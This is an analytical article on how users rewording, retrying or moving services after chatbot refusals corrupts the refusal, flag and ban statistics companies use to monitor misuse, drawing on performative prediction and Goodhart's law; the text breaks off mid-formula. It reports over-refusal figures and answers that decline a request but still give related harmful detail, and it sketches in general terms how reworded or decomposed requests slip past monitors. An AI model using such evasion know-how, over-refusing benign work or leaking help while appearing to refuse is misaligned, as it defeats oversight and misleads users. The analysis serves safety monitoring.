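# How users learning to evade safeguards corrupts the statistics used to monitor deployed AI

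## Refusal rates, flag rates and what they count

Companies that run AI chatbots set usage policies, which may forbid help with fraud or with writing malicious software, for example. A request is harmful if fulfilling it would break the policy, however the person words it, and an answer is harmful if it fulfils such a request. A safeguard is anything that stops or limits harmful answers, such as the model's own refusal, a separate program that blocks the exchange, or a ban on the account. Companies use statistics from these safeguards to track how often the policy comes into play. The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines, and the flag rate is the share that a monitor marks as harmful. A monitor is any classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) or human reviewer that checks the traffic for harm.

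A fall in refusal or flag rates does not necessarily mean that fewer people are trying to do harm, because people notice safeguards and react to them. After a refusal, a user may try again, reword the request, leave, or return with wording that has worked for somebody else, and any of these changes what the company counts next. A reactive shift is a change in traffic caused by people's reaction to the safeguard itself. How badly it distorts a statistic depends on what that statistic counts, which is often less than its name suggests.

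### The path of one request

The layers of safeguards vary between companies, but a request to a well-guarded chatbot follows roughly this route.

An input classifier analyzes the user's request. Anthropic uses its own Claude models as input classifiers. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes several classifiers running at once, each for a specific type of violation, and a separate check that compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. Each time a classifier detects a possible violation, the company can log a flag and, if the flag stops the request, a block.

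A blocked request sometimes still gets an answer. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, with extra classifiers around it. Anthropic explained at the launch that when those classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers), a less capable model answers instead and the user is notified. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model lists one further trigger, work on building frontier AI systems. These events are logged as "fallbacks", and a plain count of them combines concerns about weapons with concerns about competing developers.

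If no earlier check fires, the request reaches the main model, which may decline it. The refusal rate counts these refusals, but they can be hard to recognise. In tests of a later version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic found answers that declined the explicit request but then gave closely related practical detail. One answer withheld an injection dose but described how to make an injection safer. Many of these answers discouraged drug use, but Anthropic's deliberately strict grading still marked them as failures, whereas someone counting refusals might have scored them as successes.

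An output classifier can then check what the model has written, and a flag at this stage can also stop the answer. The biology classifiers described in Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) look for restricted requests and harmful output.

Review continues after the user has the answer. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. The assessment records whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm, how urgently a human should look at it, and whether Claude refused. A flag at this stage comes too late to block the response, but it can send the case to an investigator. Anthropic also keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread across many requests.

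The last step is action against the account. OpenAI's biology safeguards combine automated detection with human review, and misuse can lead to suspension or, in egregious cases, a report to the police. The statistics at this step are the numbers of bans, appeals and reversed bans.

A harmful answer that gets past every safeguard isn't counted in the flags, refusals or bans, and the conversation looks ordinary in the logs.

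### One table of counts

Suppose a chatbot receives 100,000 requests, one monitor reads them all, and somebody knows which are harmful. In practice, no company knows this.

| | Monitor flags | Monitor does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless requests | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,790 | 98,210 | 100,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all requests that are harmful, whether or not a monitor flagged them. Here it is 1,000 in 100,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful requests that the monitor flags, 800 in 1,000, or 80%. The remaining 20% is the false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of *harmless* requests that the monitor flags, 990 in 99,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 800 in 1,790, or about 45%. More than half of this monitor's flags are wrong, even though it flags only 1% of harmless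 requests, because harmless requests outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1.

Precision changes with the prevalence of misuse, as do some popular summary scores. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) avoids such a score because misuse is much rarer in the world than in a benchmark. It instead reports recall with the false positive rate capped at 10%.

Every flag falls either on a harmful request or on a harmless one, which gives an identity:

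**flag rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate**

With the numbers above, the flag rate is 0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0179, or 1.79%. The company observes this rate but does not directly observe any of the three quantities that determine it. If the rate fell to 1.39%, a drop of more than a fifth, a change in any one of the three could explain the entire drop.

| | Harmful requests | Recall | False positive rate | Flags | Harmful requests not flagged |
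|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 1,000 | 80% | 1% | 1,790 | 200 |
| Less harmful use | 494 | 80% | 1% | 1,390 | 99 |
| Lower recall | 1,000 | 40% | 1% | 1,390 | 600 |
| Fewer false alarms | 1,000 | 80% | 0.596% | 1,390 | 200 |

The same 1,390 flags are compatible with a halving of the harmful requests that slip past the monitor and with a tripling of them. (Slipping past the monitor is not yet a harmful answer, since the model may still decline.)

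A flag rate can fall steeply simply because the classifier raises fewer false alarms. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then rewrote the rules behind the classifier and retrained it. In Anthropic's testing, the August 2026 update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The company could be fairly confident that this drop came from fewer false alarms, because it had made the change itself and had checked that the new classifier still generally flagged dangerous material. An outsider who saw only the fallback count could not have told whether the cause was fewer false alarms or a collapse in recall.

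The identity also shows that the flag rate responds only weakly to recall, the quantity one would most like to know. A one-point change in recall moves the flag rate by the prevalence times one point, so at a prevalence of 1%, a one-point change in the false positive rate moves it 99 times as much. If prevalence is 0.1% and the false positive rate is 1%, a monitor that went from catching every harmful request to catching none would lower the flag rate only from 1.10% to 1.00%, which an analyst could easily mistake for noise.

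Having people check a sample of the flags helps because it gives an estimate of precision. Multiplying precision by the flag rate removes the false alarms, and the result equals prevalence times recall. But different combinations of prevalence and recall can give the same result. In the example it is 0.8%, which could be a prevalence of 1% with 80% recall or 2% with 40% recall. To separate the two, someone has to look at traffic that no monitor flagged.

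Published recall figures also depend on which conversations they are measured against. Zhang and colleagues tested self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 against a stronger classifier. At a 1% false positive rate, self-assessment caught 78% of the conversations that the stronger classifier had marked as possibly harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. Conversations that both missed do not enter the calculation, so recall of all harmful conversations could be a good deal lower. Since June 2026, self-assessment has also found large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified, so the flags from those methods had understated the problem.

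### Messages, conversations and accounts

Each of these rates needs a unit, such as messages, conversations or accounts, and the choice can change the rate by an order of magnitude. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand, at random. About 2% of twenty-message conversations will contain a false flag, as will 63% of accounts that send a thousand messages. Real errors cluster on certain topics and users, so both percentages would be lower in practice, but a rate per message still can't be substituted for a rate per account.

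Refusal and flag rates depend as much on the traffic as on the unit counted. At launch, Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that outside testers met the same safeguards far more often. The model refused about 35% of one set of long, many-step tasks, and another firm reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. These figures are compatible because they are averages over different people asking for different things, in units of different length.

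Even whether something counts as harmful depends on whether the unit is a message, a conversation or an account. Pramod and colleagues define a decomposition attack as one in which a user splits a harmful goal into sub-requests that are each innocuous. A count of harmful messages would miss such an attack, although the conversation as a whole is harmful. If the user spreads the pieces over several conversations, the harm is visible only across the account. This matters in practice for the gravest kinds of misuse. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, OpenAI's work with biosecurity experts led it to conclude that making a biological weapon would take weeks or months of sustained interaction with an AI system, so the company looked for patterns of prolonged use as well as dangerous questions.

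What a refusal rate shows also depends on whether we count messages or conversations. Suppose one person asks for something harmful five times in a conversation, and the model declines four times and complies on the fifth. The refusal rate by message is 80%, which looks like strong protection, but a count by conversation would record a failure because the person got the answer. A refusal shows only that a safeguard fired at one moment. It doesn't show whether the person later got the answer by rewording the request, opening another account or using a competitor's model. Nor does it show that the person meant harm, because models sometimes refuse innocent questions, and people rephrase those too.

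### What companies publish

Anthropic has published half-yearly counts of the accounts it bans, first in *Platform Security* (2025), then in *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and the January 2026 and July 2026 editions of that page.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 |
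| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 |

Anthropic presents the numbers as an account of how it enforces its rules. The nearly eightfold jump in 2026 may reflect tougher enforcement or a surge in misuse, but the counts alone can't show which, because Anthropic gives neither the total number of accounts nor a breakdown of bans by reason. Its help pages list both repeated violations of the usage policy and opening an account from an unsupported location as reasons for a ban. In August 2025 Anthropic's description of the figure mentioned only the usage policy, but by January 2026 it also included the terms of service and the rules on supported regions. The figure also counts accounts rather than people, so one person who opens fifty accounts can add fifty to the total.

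Appeals show only some of the mistakes in banning accounts. In late 2025, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3%. In the first half of 2026, it received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11%. The rate may have risen because bans became less accurate or because reviewers became more lenient. The figures cover only people who appealed, and they don't include harmful accounts that Anthropic never banned.

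Reports of child sexual abuse material show how much a statistic's meaning depends on the unit counted. For January to June 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline, the reporting channel of the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, up 69% from 75,027 a year earlier. OpenAI notes that it may submit several reports about the same user or piece of content, so the number of offenders may have changed at a different rate. Anthropic counted 5,005 pieces of content in late 2025 but 15,079 reports in early 2026, so its two figures can't be used to compute a trend.

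Anthropic gave the figure of less than 5% of sessions for Fable 5 to reassure customers that the safeguards would seldom interfere with their work, and it is a reasonable statistic for that purpose. It does not set an upper bound on the share of sessions that are harmful, or on the share of harmful sessions that get past the safeguards.

### Over-refusal and protection

Over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests, raises the refusal rate just as declining harmful ones does, so a high refusal rate can come from a model that is only overcautious. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) measured how often 21 openly downloadable models refused benign prompts and how often they produced unsafe content in response to toxic ones. Across the models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032). On one benchmark, the small model Airavata refused 40.7% of benign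 prompts and still produced unsafe content for 11.7% of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B scored below 1% on both. The unsafe-content figures should be read with some caution because they varied substantially with the AI model that judged the answers, whereas the over-refusal figures hardly did.

Developers now tend to report how models handle unsafe requests separately from how often they refuse unnecessarily. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claimed improvement both in "safely completing" unsafe requests and in avoiding unnecessary refusals. A safe completion doesn't have to be a refusal, so a model's refusal rate can fall with no loss of protection if the model learns to give harmless partial help instead.

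Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 likewise pair a harmless response rate, the share of harmful prompts for which the answer did not facilitate the harm, with an over-refusal rate on benign prompts. With the consumer website's settings, Fable 5.1 scored 99.53% and 0.34%. Claude Sonnet 5 refused benign prompts more than four times as often, at 1.54%, and its harmless response rate was slightly lower, at 99.20%. Anthropic ran these tests without its production classifiers, on prompts already sorted into harmful and benign. Because of that sorting, neither rate depends on how common harmful prompts are, which is an advantage over a refusal rate from live traffic. However, the tests use single prompts from a prepared list, so they don't include users who try again after a refusal.

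## How the counts can fall while harmful answers rise

A monitor catches some wordings of a request far more often than others, so the single value for recall in the identity that links it to prevalence and the flag rate is an average. That average can change when people change how they ask, even if the monitor stays the same.

### Plain and reworded requests

Split the harmful requests into plainly worded ones and reworded ones. Each group has its own flag rate and its own answer rate, meaning the share of requests that end in a harmful answer after every safeguard has acted. If "true flags" are the flags that fall on harmful requests, then

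**true flags = plain requests × plain flag rate + reworded requests × reworded flag rate**

**harmful answers = plain requests × plain answer rate + reworded requests × reworded answer rate**

A plain request for harmful content adds a lot to the monitoring counts and little to the number of harmful answers, while a reworded request does the reverse. When users switch from plain requests to reworded ones, the counts can therefore fall while harmful answers rise.

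In an invented example, a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests in each of two weeks. In the first week, 1,000 of them are harmful, all plainly worded. Of these, the monitor flags 90% and the chatbot gives harmful answers to 5%. In the second week, 1,200 requests are harmful, and users have reworded 60% of them. Of the reworded requests, the monitor flags only 20% and the chatbot gives harmful answers to 50%. In both weeks, the monitor also wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests.

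| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, plain | 1,000 | 480 |
| Harmful requests, reworded | 0 | 720 |
| True flags | 900 | 432 + 144 = 576 |
| Harmful answers | 50 | 24 + 360 = 384 |
| False alarms | 999 | 999 |
| All flags | 1,899 | 1,575 |

Total flags fall by 17% while harmful answers rise more than sevenfold. The extra 200 requests explain little of this. If everyone had kept asking plainly, 1,200 harmful requests would have produced 1,080 true flags and 60 harmful answers. The rates are made up, but the pattern is realistic. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) measured more answers and fewer flags when the aim of a request was less explicit.

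Harmful answers can rise well before the count of true flags falls. If people reword about 21% of 1,200 harmful requests, the count stays at 900 from one week to the next, and someone watching only that count would miss the rise in harmful answers from 50 to about 176.

Recall in the example drops from 90% to 48%, although the monitor treats each kind of wording as it did before. If the company retested the monitor on saved week 1 requests, its recall would still be 90%. Medicine has a similar problem, called the "spectrum effect". Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity (the medical term for recall) where the disease is rarer. Unlike users evading a monitor, patients do not change their symptoms to avoid detection, so a doctor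 can measure sensitivity in the new population and expect the figure to last for a while.

False alarms make up 53% of the flags in the first week and 63% in the second, and they make the drop in total flags smaller than the drop in true flags. If reviewers checked the flags and removed the false alarms, they would find that true flags had dropped by 36%, which looks even more like good news. They would also notice that a smaller share of flags was correct. A team that concluded the classifier had become noisier might raise the threshold for flagging, and the monitor would then probably miss even more of the reworded requests.

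Total flags could again fall by almost as much if there were fewer false alarms. For example, people with innocent questions might learn which phrases set off the monitor and trigger about a third fewer false alarms.

Counts can also mislead when they rise. Meta's *Content actioned* (2024) warns that its count of removed posts can do this, using the example of spammers who share 10 million posts containing the same malicious link. Once Meta detects the link, it removes all the posts and the count rises sharply, mainly because the spammers chose an attack that was easy to catch. The count may then drop sharply even if detection keeps improving.

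### One person learns, then a hundred

The weekly example compares two moments but doesn't show how people get from one to the other. Suppose a person who wants a harmful answer gets it on the fourth wording, after three refusals. The refusal rate for that visit is 75%. On later visits the person starts with the wording that worked, and the refusal rate for those visits is 0%. After ten visits, the log contains 13 requests, three refusals and ten harmful answers.

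Suppose, in another invented example, that 100 people each want one harmful answer a week. At first, each person asks once, gets a refusal, and doesn't try again until the next week. Then some of them start trying different wordings, and each finds one that works on the fourth try.

| Week | Ask once and stop | Search | Know a wording | Requests | Refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
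| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 220 | 180 | 40 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 220 | 140 | 80 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 80 | 160 | 60 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Refusals climb from 100 to 180 and then fall to zero, while harmful answers rise until everybody gets one. On a large service, where harmful requests are a tiny part of the traffic, the overall refusal rate would rise and fall the same way. The company would be most worried in week 2, when most of the 100 still get no harmful answer, and would relax in weeks 4 and 5, when the safeguard is stopping nobody.

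Real users vary more than this. Some never find a wording that works, and new people keep arriving. If 20 newcomers a week go through the same search, refusals settle at 60 a week, however many experienced users there are. The count then measures how many people are still learning. If newcomers get a working wording from somebody else, they skip the search, and the count no longer measures even that. If the company updates its safeguards so that the old wordings fail, experienced users have to search again and refusals jump, so a sudden rise can be a sign that the update worked.

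### Four reactions to a refusal

The people in the examples so far have mostly kept trying. Others give up or take the request to another service, and each reaction affects the statistics differently.

| Reaction | Flags and refusals | All requests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up | Fall | Fall slightly | Fall |
| Moving to another service | Fall | Fall slightly | Fall here, may continue elsewhere |
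| Retrying in the same words | Rise | Rise | Rise somewhat |
| Rewording | Rise during the search, then fall | Rise during the search, then return to normal | Rise |

The published rates divide flags and refusals by all requests. With a million requests a week, a few hundred people barely change that total. Closing an account has a larger effect, because the person's harmless requests disappear too, which raises the rate slightly.

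A safeguard is meant to make people give up on harmful requests. When they do, harm falls by less than the drop in flags suggests, because the safeguard was often already stopping them. At the rates in the weekly example, if 500 people stop sending plain requests, there are 450 fewer flags but only 25 fewer harmful answers. If just 56 others switch to rewording their requests, they add those 25 answers back. True flags would then have fallen from 900 to about 411, with no change in the number of harmful answers.

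Retrying in the same words can work because models answer with some randomness. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used this randomness to measure how refusals affect whether users carry on, because the same model will sometimes refuse a prompt and sometimes answer a nearly identical one. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one answer. They also produce many flags, so this is the one reaction that makes harmful use look worse in a count of flags than in a count of people.

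Moving to another service leaves almost no trace. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. According to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026), the user came back a few weeks later to update a report, which indicated that the campaign had gone ahead, probably with Chinese models running on local machines. OpenAI could see this only because the user came back, and a table of refusals would still count the case as a success.

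It is harder to say how often people move to another model. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) fitted a model of users' choices to data from LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two chatbots. They found that strict moderation by proprietary models allows weaker open-source models to compete for risky prompts. Because the data only cover preferences between pairs of answers on one site, they don't show how many people go elsewhere after a chatbot refuses a real request.

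Even a complete record of refusals does not show which people gave up and which got through. Researchers who study illegal border crossings have the same problem, which the National Academies' *Administrative Data on Undocumented Migration Across U.S. Borders* describes with a formal model. The model has separate probabilities for attempting a crossing, being caught, and trying again after being caught. The US Border Patrol takes fingerprints, so it can tell when it catches the same person twice.

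Suppose border agents catch 1,000 people on their first attempt and 200 of them again on their second. The chance of trying again multiplied by the chance of capture is then 20%. If everyone who was caught tried again, the chance of capture was 20%, so 5,000 people made a first attempt and 4,000 of them got through. If only half tried again, the chance of capture was 40%, so 2,500 people made a first attempt and 1,500 got through. Earlier researchers avoided this ambiguity by assuming that everyone keeps trying until they succeed, but surveys of migrants contradicted the assumption.

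Unlike border authorities, a chatbot company has records of the attempts that succeeded, though it can't recognise them as harmful. But the company is worse off in that rewording lowers the chance of a refusal from one attempt to the next, whereas the simple border model uses the same chance of capture for first and repeat attempts in a given period.

### When a falling count is good news

In week 1 of the example, there was one harmful answer for every 18 true flags. In week 2 there were two for every three, a twelvefold increase. If this ratio stays constant, harmful answers fall in proportion to true flags. It stays constant if the safeguards don't change and the remaining users ask in the same mix of wordings as before. A company can check its own records to see whether the safeguards changed, but to see whether the mix of wordings changed, it has to look at requests the monitor did not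 flag.

Changes in the safeguards can stop the counts from tracking harm even if users don't adapt. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that after Meta stopped searching proactively for most kinds of violation, its removals of hateful posts on Facebook fell to 3.4 million, the lowest since 2018. Meta's estimates of how common violent content and harassment were on the site rose.

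If the aim is to reduce harm in the world and not only on one service, the company also needs to know where people went. Criminologists call it displacement when offenders change what they do in order to go on offending. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing distinguishes spatial displacement, a move to targets in another place, from tactical displacement, a change of method. These correspond roughly to using another service and to rewording. (Payment fraud has its own version, as when chip cards pushed fraudsters from shop tills to online purchases.)

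The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 49* describes two cases with very different outcomes. From 1970, all new cars sold in Britain had to have steering locks, and new cars fell from 20.9% of stolen cars in 1969 to 5.1% in 1973. Thieves turned to older cars, and total car theft stayed roughly constant, although the locks seem to have reduced theft for temporary use in the long run. In West Germany, once motorbike riders had to wear helmets, a thief without one was easy to spot. Motorbike thefts fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to about 50,000 in 1986. Over the same period, car thefts rose by only about 6,000, and bicycle thefts were lower at the end than at the start.

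Anyone who counted only thefts of new cars or only thefts of motorbikes would have reported success in both countries. Researchers could tell the cases apart because they also had figures for what thieves might have stolen instead. The German case is a reason not to be too suspicious of falling counts, since bringing a helmet is easy and most would-be thieves apparently didn't bother. Some people who ask a chatbot for something harmful on a whim may be just as easy to put off.

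Treyger, Robbins and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling the Impact of Border-Enforcement Measures*, found that the US Border Patrol caught fewer people in zones where it had put up fixed surveillance towers. They concluded that the towers had deterred some migrants from crossing there, but stressed that the results were ambiguous. They also found weaker signs that surveillance from tethered balloons raised the number of arrests, which they took to mean that agents were seeing more. Both readings are plausible, but together they show how easily either a fall or a rise in arrests can be interpreted as success.

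### Goodhart's law

People often explain this kind of failure with Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart. In the early 1970s, central banks began to target whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most closely. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, often worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart said at a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people put pressure on it for purposes of control. He later called this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation, in an encyclopedia entry titled *Goodhart's law*. The version most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

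Goodhart's original wording fits this case better than Strathern's. The regularity is the ratio of harmful answers to true flags, and the pressure comes from the safeguard. This regularity can collapse without anyone making the flag rate a target, and the distortion would be just as bad if the company never looked at that rate. Users reword requests to get answers, and most of them don't know what the company's flag rate is.

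*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) draws a related distinction between the social scientist Donald Campbell's concern that people exploit a metric and Goodhart's observation that inferences about a system break down when its rules change. Evasion of safeguards is mainly the problem Goodhart noticed. Of the four variants in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), the closest match is the adversarial one, where agents whose goals differ from the regulator's break the link between measure and goal. The match is loose because the paper's examples mostly involve agents who respond to the metric itself.

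Strathern's version does apply to the company's own staff. If managers reward a team for a lower refusal rate, the team can get one by loosening the classifier. Goodhart's entry makes a similar point about public authorities, which may change their own behaviour, or overlook manipulation by others, so that they can claim to have met their targets. Hiding the target from users would not stop staff from doing this, and users would keep rewording their requests even if the company abolished the target.

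A monitor that only records, and never blocks or bans, avoids the problem if it is the only safeguard, because users have nothing to react to. But if the model also refuses requests, users learn to reword them, and if the new wording happens to get past the monitor too, its count falls along with the others.

The law is also no guide to how much damage to expect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form, where pushing a metric too far is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, where it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps between the metric and the goal occur. Their proofs concern metrics that somebody optimises, but the distinction also applies here. If reworded requests in the weekly example had been answered only 5% of the time, like plain ones, week 2 would have had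 60 harmful answers, and the drop in flags would merely have been uninformative. If they were answered 50% of the time, a company that preferred whichever arrangement produced fewer flags would choose the one with 334 more harmful answers.

The main question is therefore how easily people can change the features that a classifier reads. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's law and machine learning*, modelled people who alter those features at a known cost, and showed that for some kinds of cost a statistician can allow for the manipulation in advance and still predict accurately. With a chatbot, a fourth attempt may take a minute's typing, and reusing a wording that worked last week takes almost no effort. The company seldom knows how many of its users are willing to make even that small effort.

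## The theory of models that change their own data

Since 2020, computer scientists have used the term *performative prediction* for their work on systems that change their own data. For example, a traffic app that reports a clear side road may send so many drivers there that the road fills up. Similarly, a monitor that blocks plainly worded harmful requests gives people a reason to reword them.

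*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that statistics could not forecast an economy, because people would act on any authoritative forecast and so change the outcome. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a forecaster can sometimes allow for this reaction. If the outcome varies continuously with the published forecast, at least one forecast will come true even after people respond to it.

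### Data that depend on the model

In ordinary machine learning, a developer collects examples, picks a loss (a score for how bad an output is) and chooses the model with the lowest average loss. This works if future cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, dropped that assumption. They wrote θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour, and D(θ) for the data that appear once that model is in use. The function D is called the distribution map. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data it brings about:

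**PR(θ) = expected loss of model θ on data drawn from D(θ)**

For a monitor, θ might be a single threshold, and D(θ) the traffic after users have adapted to it. The formula contains θ twice, and it is easy to update only one instance. For example, a company that tests a new monitor on last month's traffic updates θ in the loss but not in D(θ), because the old monitor helped to produce that traffic.

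The map leaves out changes in traffic that have nothing to do with the model. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call these changes exogenous and those the model causes endogenous. Telling the two apart requires separate methods. The map also depends only on the current model, so deploying the same model twice must produce the same data both times. But chatbot users remember which wordings worked, so D(θ) is best read as the traffic after everyone has finished adapting.

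### Stable and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this one brings about. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. A stable model can differ from an optimal one.

Perdomo and colleagues showed this with a biased coin, and *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) adapts the example to loans. Suppose a lender predicts that applicants in the stronger of two groups will repay with probability 0.5 + θ, and those in the weaker group with probability 0.5 − θ. The predictions affect what happens to the applicants, so the true probability of repayment is 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2θ for the stronger group and 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2θ for the weaker group. Both 0.2s are chosen for illustration. The loss is the squared error.

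| Model | Predicted repayment, stronger group | Actual repayment | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores its own effect (θ = 0.20) | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable (θ = 0.25) | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal (θ = 0.33) | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

The stable model's predictions are exactly right for the data they produce, while the optimal model's are wrong but give a lower loss, because they are exaggerated in a way that pushes the two groups further apart and makes repayment easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering the loss this way "steering", to distinguish it from learning. The loss alone doesn't show whether an improvement came from learning or steering.

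Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. A company can collect data under its current model, fit the best model to those data and see whether it gets the same model. To check optimality, it would have to know how people would react to every other model it might have deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a company sees there give it no reason to doubt its model. In general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) note in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*.

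### Repeated retraining

When data shift, the usual response is to retrain on the latest data, deploy the result and repeat. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this process settles at a single stable model if

**ε < γ / β**

The sensitivity ε is the most the data distribution can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The shift is measured by the "earth mover's distance", which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, counted as amount moved times distance moved. β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change a little. The developer uses this slope to decide which way to adjust the model. γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and a larger γ means the data more clearly favour one model. Retraining therefore settles if people react weakly to changes in the model and the data clearly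 favour one model.

Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the loan example, the distance shrinks to a fifth each round, so a lender who starts at θ = 0 moves to 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on towards 0.25. Under a further condition on the loss, the distance between any stable model and any optimal one is also bounded by a quantity proportional to ε, so the bound is loose when people react strongly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) stresses that stable models can be far from optimal and looks for conditions under which a developer can minimise performative risk directly.

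If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least one half and 1 otherwise. If the developer keeps retraining on the latest outcome, the model's prediction will alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

Even where a stable model exists in such cases, a cleverer method is unlikely to find it efficiently in general. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once εβ/γ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete. This makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which researchers believe there is no efficient algorithm. The result holds even if the loss is squared error and the data shift in proportion to the parameters. Anagnostides and colleagues also proved that any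 method that works by fitting models to the resulting data can need exponentially many fits.

The change from easy to hard is abrupt, but according to Anagnostides and colleagues, a 2025 result by Diakonikolas implies that an efficient method still exists if the ratio exceeds 1 by no more than roughly the tolerated error. These are all worst-case results, and the difficulty grows with the number of parameters. A company setting a single threshold could try a range of values, but a company retraining a classifier with millions of parameters has no general assurance that another round will bring it closer to a solution.

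### The jury and the contestant

Performative prediction allows for any kind of reaction. *Strategic classification* is the special case in which people change their features on purpose to get a better result. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that the number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school. If a school used this number to select pupils, parents could buy books that no one reads.

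"Strategic Classification" models this as a game with two players. The jury publishes a classifier, and the contestant sees it and may then change their features, at a cost that both players know. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so the contestant makes a change only if it costs less than 2. The jury wants its decisions to match the truth about the contestant's original features. This goal suits misuse monitoring, because a harmful request is still harmful after rewording.

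The distribution map for this game comes from drawing a person at random, working out their best response to the classifier, and recording their changed features with their true label, which stays the same. Perdomo and colleagues pointed out that the jury's best strategy is then the performatively optimal model.

Sometimes the jury can fully correct for gaming by raising the bar. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) describes applicants who score from 1 to 100 and deserve a place if their true score is at least 50. Suppose the effort of raising a score by three points exactly offsets the benefit of a place, so nobody raises it by more than two. If the jury sets the bar at 52, applicants with a true score of 50 or 51 will make the effort to reach it, and those below 50 won't find it worthwhile. Every decision is then correct, though some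 deserving applicants have to make an extra effort to get in.

With more complicated features, the jury's problem quickly becomes intractable. Hardt and colleagues found efficient methods for "separable" costs, where the cost of a change is the difference between a value for the new features and a value for the old ones, as with the price of books. For general costs, they proved that even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard. Anagnostides and colleagues have since shown that even the weaker goal of finding a classifier that no change to a single label would improve is PLS-hard, which puts it among local search problems that researchers presume to be hard.

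### A monitor with one threshold

Suppose a monitor scores each request for explicitness on a scale from 0 to 1 and blocks everything above 0.6. Harmful requests are spread evenly over the scale, so the monitor flags 40% of them. Now suppose users can lower the explicitness of a request by up to 0.3 before the answer stops being useful to them. Everyone between 0.6 and 0.9 rewords down to 0.6, and only the top tenth, who can't get low enough, are still flagged. If *m* is the largest reduction people will make, then

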